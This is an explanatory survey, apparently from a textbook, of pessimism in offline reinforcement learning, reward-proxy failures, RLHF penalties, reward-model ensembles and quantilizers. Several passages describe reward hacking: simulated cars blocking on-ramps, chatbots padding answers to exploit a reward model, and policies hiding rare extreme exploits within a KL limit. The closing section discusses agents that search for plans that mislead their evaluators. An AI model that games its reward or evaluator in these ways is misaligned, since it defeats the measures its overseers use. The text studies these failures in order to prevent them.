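In the robot arm experiments, data from the worse demonstrator produced far better policies. Noisy data contain bad actions, which expert data lack, and recoveries from mistakes, which a policy needs once it has strayed from the expert's path. On seven Atari games, CQL with noisy data also outperformed cloning with expert data.

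Noisy data also have a theoretical advantage on long tasks. If the data cover the optimal policy well enough, the conservative method's bound on loss grows with $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the task, while the bound for cloning an expert grows with $H$. But at the coverage needed for this rate, the conservative method's bound is larger than 1, the greatest possible loss, so the experiments are better evidence.

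Offline reinforcement learning has another advantage over cloning when no single episode shows the whole solution. Suppose one recorded robot walks from A to B and another from B to C. A cloned policy can copy either walk, but nothing in its training favors joining them. Keeping only the most successful episodes before cloning doesn't help, because neither robot went from A to C. A critic can learn a high value for continuing from B to C, and bootstrapping passes that value back to A. Fu and colleagues call this stitching, and the mazes in D4RL test for it.

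Stitching often takes more than one round of policy improvement. On the noisy Atari data, a method that improved the policy only once did significantly worse than CQL, even though Kumar and colleagues chose the single-round method's settings by testing it in the games.

### Too little pessimism, or too much

Without tuning, CQL did worse than behavioral cloning on nine of the eleven expert datasets in that study. Tuning is hard partly because the right strength for a constraint or penalty depends on the critic's errors, which the designer doesn't know.

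Designers can't rely on the critic's value estimates to choose how strong the pessimism should be. In the earlier example, a state has actions worth 2, 10 and 0, and the critic wrongly values the last one at 15. The table compares the critic's estimate of each policy's value with the true value, for different weights $\beta$ on a KL penalty.

| Penalty weight β | Policy's estimated value | Policy's true value |
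|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Very large | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Picking the setting with the highest estimated value would give the worst policy of the five, because maximization bias affects the choice of settings as well as actions. Picking the setting with the most accurate critic doesn't work either, since that leads to copying the data.

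Kumar and colleagues used an existing procedure that checks the values for warning signs during training. When CQL's values became extremely negative, they took this as a sign of overfitting and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the critic. When the values were fairly stable, they instead added a term to help the network use more of its capacity. This approach needed no trials in the environment and improved most of the scores in their table, but they acknowledge that it doesn't solve every tuning problem.

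### Hidden tuning

Many published scores depend on trials that someone working truly offline couldn't run. Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by designating some D4RL tasks for tuning and others for final evaluation. But *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many later papers still tested policies in the target environment, chose the best settings and published the resulting scores. The number of trials varied between papers and often went unreported, so a higher score might reflect a better method or just more tuning. Some papers also used different settings for each task.

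Jackson and colleagues distinguish four versions of the problem:

- The designer trains one policy and deploys it without any trials.
- The designer trains several policies and tests them in the environment before choosing one.
- The designer deploys one of several policies and may switch to another after seeing how it performs.
- The designer deploys one policy, which continues to learn.

They argue that most papers implicitly work on the version with tests before deployment, and propose a way to measure how many tests a method needs:

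1. For each method, fix a range of settings and use it for every dataset.
2. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from this range and train a policy with each.
3. Take eight of these policies at random and test them one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm decides which policy to test next.
4. After each test, find the policy that currently looks best and record its true average return.

Repeating the last two steps 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes. A good method should perform well after only a few episodes.

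On nine D4RL datasets, no method was consistently best. ReBRAC, a behaviour-constrained descendant of TD3+BC, ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of tests, and implicit Q-learning did so on four. The model-based methods MOPO and MOReL did poorly on everything except robot locomotion, the setting in which earlier researchers had developed them. On the other datasets, they never ranked above sixth out of ten or beat behaviour cloning.

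Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their software for combining parts of earlier methods because they judged that its performance didn't justify its complexity. CQL had strong results on the robot arm, but those came from different tasks and, on expert data, after careful tuning. The difference between these findings may have as much to do with how each group tuned CQL as with the method itself.

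Testing more policies sometimes made the final choice worse because of what Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, which have a lower average return than the best policy but occasionally do better than it ever does. For example, suppose a good policy always earns 60, and each of three distractors earns 100 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise, an average of 44. A designer who has tested only the good policy will choose it. After one episode with each of the four, there is a 66% chance that a distractor has the highest score and is chosen, and the average return of the chosen policy falls to about 49. Further episodes would correct the mistake, but in a hospital or on a real robot, each one carries risk or expense.

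### Is the critic really the weak point?

Most of the methods so far try to improve the critic's estimates or protect the policy from its errors. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* whether those errors are what usually limits performance. They chose methods that finish training the critic before training the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each separately. If giving either one more data improves performance, that component was limiting it.

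The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs. It compared three ways of turning a critic into a policy: weighted cloning (as in implicit Q-learning), a value-gradient method with a cloning term (as in TD3+BC), and taking the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a cloned policy.

The table gives scores averaged over all the amounts of data. The scale differs between tasks, so only scores for the same task are comparable.

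| Task | How the critic learned | Weighted cloning | Value gradient with cloning | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | Implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | Sarsa | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Hopper, D4RL | Implicit Q-learning | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Hopper, D4RL | Sarsa | 56 | 61 | 50 |
| Large ant maze | Implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
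| Large ant maze | Sarsa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value-gradient method did at least about as well as weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic. On Walker, switching from weighted cloning to the value-gradient method roughly doubled the score, while changing how the critic learned made much less difference. The main exception was the large ant maze, where the critic mattered most and no policy could make up for a critic trained with Sarsa.

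Weighted cloning seems to waste much of what the critic has learned. If one recorded action has a weight of $e^{10}$ and another $e^2$, the first counts about 3,000 times as much. A handful of examples can then dominate training, and the policy overfits to them. Weighted cloning also tends to keep the policy within the range of recorded actions, while the value-gradient method can go a little beyond it.

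In one ant maze, the strength of the cloning term also determined whether more policy data helped, as it did when the term was strong, or more critic data, as it did when the term was weak. An intermediate strength did well with almost any amount of either. But Park and colleagues tuned this strength separately for every amount of data using the policies' actual scores, so the table shows what each method can do with good tuning. A designer who can't test policies this way may not see the same advantage.

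Their other finding concerns states that the dataset doesn't contain. They took policies trained offline on six D4RL tasks and let them continue learning online. During the online training, they measured how far the policies' actions were from an expert's, both in states from the dataset and in states the policies reached themselves. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the error only in the states the policies reached, and this error was also the best predictor of performance. The policies had apparently already learned about as much as they could about the states in the dataset.

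This suggests collecting data from a wide range of states, even if many of the recorded actions are poor. In two tasks, adding noise to an expert's actions generally improved the policies trained on the resulting data, much as noisy data had helped CQL.

### Longer tasks

Results on the large ant maze suggested that the critic matters more when the goal is far away. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* on four of the hardest OGBench robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two different button puzzles and crossing a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each task, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also removed test goals that might require knowledge from outside the data, so poor coverage was unlikely to explain a failure.

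One study tested four methods on four tasks: flow behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning, SAC+BC (soft actor-critic with a cloning penalty) and contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns which states tend to follow each action and doesn't bootstrap. No method solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps. All of them failed completely at rearranging cubes, and their scores on the other tasks often stopped improving well below 100%. A network 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, helped on some tasks but still failed on the cubes.

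To find the cause, Park and colleagues built a simple task resembling a combination lock, with a long row of states and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained one DQN agent with ordinary targets and another with targets that added up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate of the remaining rewards. The data covered the lock evenly, so neither agent needed pessimism.

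Both agents fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the ordinary agent's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. This is because errors add up over bootstrapping steps. In a lock of 4,096 states, an error of 0.01 per bootstrapping step would put the value at the start off by about 41 with ordinary targets but only 0.64 with 64-step targets. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to help.

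Adding up several rewards before bootstrapping also substantially improved SAC+BC on many of the robot tasks, with no other change to the networks or the training objective. On the cube tasks, it was more important to split the policy into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that chooses actions to reach it.

Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA. A cloned policy proposes several intermediate goals, a critic picks the one with the highest value, and another cloned policy works towards it. Together with a variant that also selects among actions in a similar way, SHARSA was the only approach to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. It works best if short stretches of the data are already close to optimal, because adding up recorded rewards gives the value of what the demonstrator did.

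The 2024 and 2025 studies are therefore consistent. A critic can be good enough on tasks of moderate length that the policy is the weaker part, but on very long tasks, small errors in the critic accumulate even when the data cover everything the agent needs. More pessimism about unfamiliar actions can't remove these errors.

### Going back online

An offline policy can be a starting point for further learning in the environment. The agent can then correct its own overestimates, but excessive pessimism becomes a problem. Suppose that after offline training, the agent's preferred action is worth 50 but estimated at 7, and another action is worth 20 but estimated at 5. The agent tries the other action once or twice and raises its estimate towards 20. This action now looks better than the preferred one, so the agent switches to it and its performance falls.

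The agent may eventually return to the better action, but it first has to learn that this action is worth more than 20. If most of the reward comes many steps later, this correction takes time to pass back through the values of the steps in between. Early online training can therefore undo what the agent learned offline, even though its original ranking of the actions was correct.

*Cal-QL* (2023) addresses this by calibrating CQL's values during offline training. It stops lowering an action's value once it falls below that of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy in the example is worth 25, the estimate for the preferred action should stay at 25 or above. The agent then has no reason to switch when it discovers that another action is worth 20. The estimate can still be too low, as pessimism requires, but it remains comparable in scale to real returns.

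### Outside the simulator

Nearly all these comparisons come from simulators, where a researcher can easily test any policy. Researchers have also applied offline learning to real robots, recommender systems and dialogue systems, but Fu and colleagues point out that those projects measured success with private systems or costly human judgements, which made the tests hard for other groups to repeat.

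Off-policy evaluation uses recorded data to estimate how well a new policy would perform. In medicine, for example, a researcher might look for patients whose doctors made the same choices as the new policy. If each treatment involves ten decisions and the doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one patient in a thousand will have received exactly the treatment it recommends, or about ten in a database of 10,000. Other estimators use more of the data, but they rely on a learned model or critic, which may be wrong in the same places as the policy.

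Large datasets don't necessarily make off-policy evaluation reliable. Fu and colleagues cite a 2017 competition on choosing online advertisements, which had an unprecedented amount of data for this purpose. The estimates still varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

Simulated benchmarks can also miss errors that would matter in practice. Most earlier tasks have no random outcomes, so they can't show whether a method overvalues an action that was just lucky, like the drug that cured both recorded patients. OGBench includes several tasks with random outcomes, where methods that make this mistake should do worse.

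## Does pessimism help when the learned reward is itself wrong?

The methods described so far assume the recorded rewards are correct, so errors come only from estimating action values from them. In many applications, though, the reward is a proxy for something the designer can't measure directly. A hospital might reward a treatment policy for short stays because it doesn't know which patients recovered, and a company might train a chatbot on a model's predictions of which answers people prefer. An agent can then maximize the recorded reward and still do badly on what the designer wanted to measure.

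### Four ways for a proxy to fail

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
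| Extremal | Optimization leads to unusual cases where the proxy and the goal no longer go together | Choosing an unrecorded action for its high estimated value |
| Causal | Acting to raise the proxy breaks its link with the goal | Sending patients home early to shorten their stays |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the proxy | Faking reviews to climb a ranking |

Maximization bias is a regressional effect, and extrapolation error is an extremal one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the source of the basketball example, compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for noise. The match with Q-learning isn't perfect, because noise in a recorded action's value averages out as records accumulate, whereas measuring a player's height more precisely doesn't show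 whether he can play.

### Errors that no lower bound can detect

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 records for each of two treatments, with a reward of 1 for every patient who goes home within a week. With treatment A, 60% go home within a week and 60% recover. Treatment B mainly hides the symptoms, so 90% go home within a week but only 40% recover. With this much data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.015 at 95% confidence. The lower bounds are 0.585 for A and 0.885 for B, so a pessimistic agent chooses B, and 40% of its patients recover instead of 60%.

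To see what remains of the usual guarantee, let the proxy value of option $i$ be $\mu_i + e_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true value and $e_i$ is the proxy's error. The central inequality still holds for the proxy values. If $k$ is the chosen option and $j$ is any other, subtracting the errors gives

$$\mu_k \;\ge\; \mu_j - 2b_j - (e_k - e_j)$$

More records shrink the margin $b_j$ but do not change $e_k - e_j$, which is 0.5 in the example. An error common to all the options would cancel in this difference.

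An ensemble wouldn't help here, because every member would be trained on the same labels and would rate B as better. Scarce data and disagreement between models can reveal an error only where the records are consistent with more than one answer. If the labels are systematically wrong, or all the models share a false assumption, the models can all give the same wrong estimate with high confidence. The hospital would need other information, such as follow-up examinations of some of its patients.

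### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Even so, pessimistic agents sometimes do well with wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, a pessimistic actor-critic method called ATAC often did much better with these rewards than both the behaviour policy and a cloned policy, and in some cases better than it did with the true rewards.

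Pessimism can keep a Hopper agent hopping under a reversed reward because of how the data were collected. An episode stops when the robot falls, so the dataset contains long stretches of hopping but nothing after a fall. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. A fully pessimistic agent gives an unrecorded future the lowest possible value, −10. If the reversed reward for hopping is −0.5 per step, hopping forever is worth −5, so the agent prefers it to falling even though every hop is penalized.

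Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct. It applies over the long run, unlike copying recorded actions one at a time, which can still lead to a fall. The effect also depends on how the dataset treats falls. Before training on wrong rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the steps that ended an episode. If those steps had stayed in, a fall might have counted as a known ending worth 0, which is better than −5.

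"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent does nearly as well as possible by the true reward if the data have a positive bias. Data have a positive bias when any policy that stays within them and does well by the wrong reward also does well by the true one. Expert data are the extreme case, since staying within them means acting like the expert. In the paper's experiments, all five methods reached expert level on the expert datasets for Walker2d and HalfCheetah when trained with wrong rewards.

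The effect disappears without such a bias. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't indicate how well the robot runs. Agents with wrong rewards usually did no better there than the behaviour policy or cloning, except on the expert data. They also generally did worse than agents with true rewards on data from many different policies, which shows many ways to survive. The choice of algorithm mattered too, as conservative Q-learning (CQL) with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d.

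The people who collected the data had built some of their intentions into it by stopping bad episodes, and pessimism made the agent follow those intentions without correcting the rewards. This complicates the advice to collect varied data. Noisy demonstrations helped CQL when the rewards were right, but when the rewards are wrong, broader data give the agent more ways to go wrong. Li and colleagues also warn that a bias can conflict with the designer's intentions, in which case even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. A high score on Hopper may also depend less on maximizing rewards than it seems to, so they recommend testing offline methods with wrong rewards as well.

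### Language models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to maximize the predicted reward minus a penalty for its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is the language model before this training.

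The language model can generate new answers throughout this training, but the reward model that scores them was trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Like an offline critic, it may be badly wrong about answers unlike those in the comparisons. The KL penalty serves as a behaviour constraint. It seems to be needed, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that true performance begins to fall if the divergence grows too large.

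Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when such a penalty is enough. They write the reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true value and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how often the base model produces answers with extremely large errors.

For example, suppose $V$ has a standard normal distribution and an answer scores 10. If the error $X$ is independent and also standard normal, $V = 5$, $X = 5$ is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as likely as $V = 0$, $X = 10$, so a high score is good evidence of quality. But if the density of large errors falls only as $1/x^4$, $V = 0$, $X = 10$ is about 17,000 times as likely as $V = 5$, $X = 5$, and the high score is probably all error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of sum. It finds only a weak effect when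 errors are normal, but when they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the value's, score and value are negatively correlated among the answers with the highest scores.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. To see how heavy tails affect a KL penalty, suppose a new policy matches the base model except that a fraction $10/t$ of its answers have errors above $t$. This raises the average score by at least 10 for any $t$. The table gives the KL divergence when the base model makes such errors with probability $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed) or $e^{-t}$ (not heavy-tailed).

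| Error above | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average score by 1,000, or by a million, while differing from the base model in only a tiny fraction of its answers. The answers are hardly any better on average, because nearly all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy also fails, because its normalizing sum, the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the base model, is infinite for every penalty weight $\beta$.

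Training might never produce these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together, which could still improve the answers. They are more concerned about adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. A policy under such a limit can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the limit by making its other answers worse.

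If the value and the error are instead independent and light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of the scores from two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed or otherwise light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

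Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that the larger model would rate highly. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring for the two models and one search method tested, but it doesn't establish that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues expect that they are not. For example, if a reward model favours long answers and padding makes answers worse, padding increases the error while lowering the value, and light tails don't guarantee better answers.

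### A steeper penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a penalty that doesn't require light tails. It assumes that the proxy has a correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, in a traffic simulation, average speed is correlated with short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The optimized cars did this by blocking a motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left the cars trying to join it waiting.

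Their guarantee has a short proof. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the true one $A$ and the proxy $B$. The proxy then splits into a part that follows the true reward and a part $Z$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$B = rA + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Let $w$ be the number of times more often the new policy $\pi$ visits a given state-action pair than the base policy does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

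$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(w-1)Z\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]} = \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The last expression defines the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. Solving the first equation for $A$ and averaging over the new policy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[A] \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[B] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a policy that improves the proxy by 2 standard deviations at a divergence of 4 must improve the true reward by at least 1 standard deviation. At a divergence of 25, the bound is −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

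This divergence is the same sum of squares as CQL's implicit penalty, applied to states as well as actions. For the three heavy-tailed policies in the table above, it is 10,000, 100,000 and 100 million, so the penalty grows as the exploits get rarer, whereas a KL penalty shrinks. The bound requires only finite variances, but it guarantees only that the policy won't do worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that guaranteeing an actual improvement is difficult.

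The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions that the learned policy and the base policy choose in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the small differences added up and took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the states visited prevents this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

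The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
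| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. On glucose, most of the further gain came from tracking the states visited, since a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9. The chatbot result is weak evidence for chi-squared, because the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, and the "true" reward there was itself a larger reward model. Each score is also for the best of several penalty weights, chosen using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy wouldn't have. The theory suggests a weight, but calculating it requires the correlation between the proxy and the unknown true reward.

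In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang and colleagues also derived a penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence between the new policy and the base model, starting from the theory of offline learning. If the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the new policy's answers can grow to about $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$. Subtracting $\beta\chi^2$ from the objective offsets this growth and leaves an error of about $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. A small $\beta$ lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors too much, while a large one makes it give up good answers that the base model seldom produces.

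The two results cover different errors. Huang and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ comes from having too few human comparisons, and it shrinks as people make more of them. Laidlaw and colleagues allow for a gap between $r$ and a correlation of 1, which can remain however much data there is. To cover that gap, the policy must stay near the base policy permanently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops Laidlaw and colleagues' framework further.

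### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to make RLHF pessimistic is to train an ensemble of reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. They found that optimizing for one reward model may not improve the score from another trained on the same data, so some exploits work on only one model, and an ensemble can catch them.

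A reward model is usually a pretrained language model that is then trained further, or fine-tuned, to predict preferences. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. As with offline critics, extra estimates help more when their errors are less alike.

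Even separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar errors. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality because informative answers are often longer. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. Several models trained on the same comparisons could all make this error, and their disagreement about a padded answer would be close to zero.

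Later work has focused on reducing the compute that ensembles need and making their members more varied. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers share most of a network between the members, while others average the parameters of models trained under different conditions. One comparison found that giving each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the network reduced reward hacking more than giving it only a separate final layer. More variety reduces the errors that members share by accident, but it can't remove a preference that the human raters put into the data.

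### Limiting the optimizer

If some errors are undetectable, a designer can limit how hard the agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what a person would be likely to do. It ranks the actions by estimated value and randomly picks one from the top fraction $q$, with actions weighted by their base probabilities.

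A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The expected amount of any harm therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody has thought of that harm or included it in the objective. If people would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes it at most one time in 10,000. A KL penalty sets no such limit, since a large enough error in the learned reward can make any possible action likely. Taylor also shows that no strategy with the same protection has a higher estimated value.

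*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the analysis. Suppose the proxy omits some effects that can only lower the true reward, and that they lower it by an average of $k$ in human demonstrations. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ of demonstrations then has an average true reward of at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$. If demonstrations average 5 on the proxy and $k = 0.1$, imitation guarantees 4.9. If the top 10% average 8, sampling from them guarantees 7. If the top 1% average 10, sampling from them guarantees only 0. When the omitted effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

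In Carey's experiments, the proxies were rightward movement for a car that had to climb out of a valley, forward lean for Hopper, and the score in a pinball game where the agent could trap the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers beat an ordinary reinforcement learner in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it didn't cover Hopper, where the method worked best.

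Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. With $q = 0.1$, ten separate choices can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be under ordinary behavior. Ranking whole sequences limits the factor to 10, but the agent must then compare complete plans. Quantilizing also offers little protection if ordinary actions already carry large risks balanced by large benefits, because the agent may multiply the risks without multiplying the benefits.

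The idealized agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them, or leaves the decision to a human mentor. The agent can't rule out a model in which an event that has never happened is disastrous, so if it is sufficiently pessimistic, it avoids causing such events, much as MOReL avoids state-action pairs it treats as unknown. This requires the set to include a suitable model, and it doesn't teach the agent to avoid harms that are already common in its experience and carry a good reward.

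### Should an agent search for high ratings at all?

Some alignment researchers think that designers should avoid creating the problem these proposals try to contain. An agent that searches a huge space of plans for the one its evaluator rates highest is, in effect, searching for the evaluator's worst overestimates, and a better search finds larger ones. Adding a penalty for uncertainty gives the agent a new evaluator, and the search will then find plans that the new evaluator overrates. Smith and Winkler's correction would work with a perfect prior, but a wide enough search will find where the prior is wrong. A quantilizer needs a base distribution and a threshold that include mostly good plans, and it's unclear how to find them.

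They would prefer an agent that cares about the outcome itself. Such an agent would still evaluate plans, but only those it had some reason to think of, and it would have no interest in a plan that looked good only because it exploited errors in the agent's judgement. A person choosing among three projects for the next month may misjudge one of them, but she isn't searching for the project description that would most distort her judgement. The optimizer's curse is mild when there are few options and the errors are modest.

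One reply is that evaluators could improve along with the agents they judge, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. The critics answer that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to mislead it. Another objection is that an agent that searches less thoroughly might lose to one that searches for the maximum. But an agent that must defend its evaluator from its own search wastes effort both on finding plans that mislead the evaluator and on guarding against them.

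*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes a position between the two. It considers a system more likely to exploit a model when the system is trained on the model's output or understands its own situation, and less likely when the system's goal is largely independent of that output. The likelihood also depends on the system's ability and computing resources. By this account, a reward model in RLHF is more likely to be exploited than a model that only inspects the finished system.

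The critics' argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and they don't object to using an evaluator during training. But the chatbots in the RLHF experiments did not need to search for flaws in the reward model or know that it existed. Training reinforced whatever answers scored well, including those the reward model scored too highly. A designer who wants an agent that cares about outcomes still has to train it, and if a learned reward guides that training, errors in the reward can shape what the agent comes to care about.
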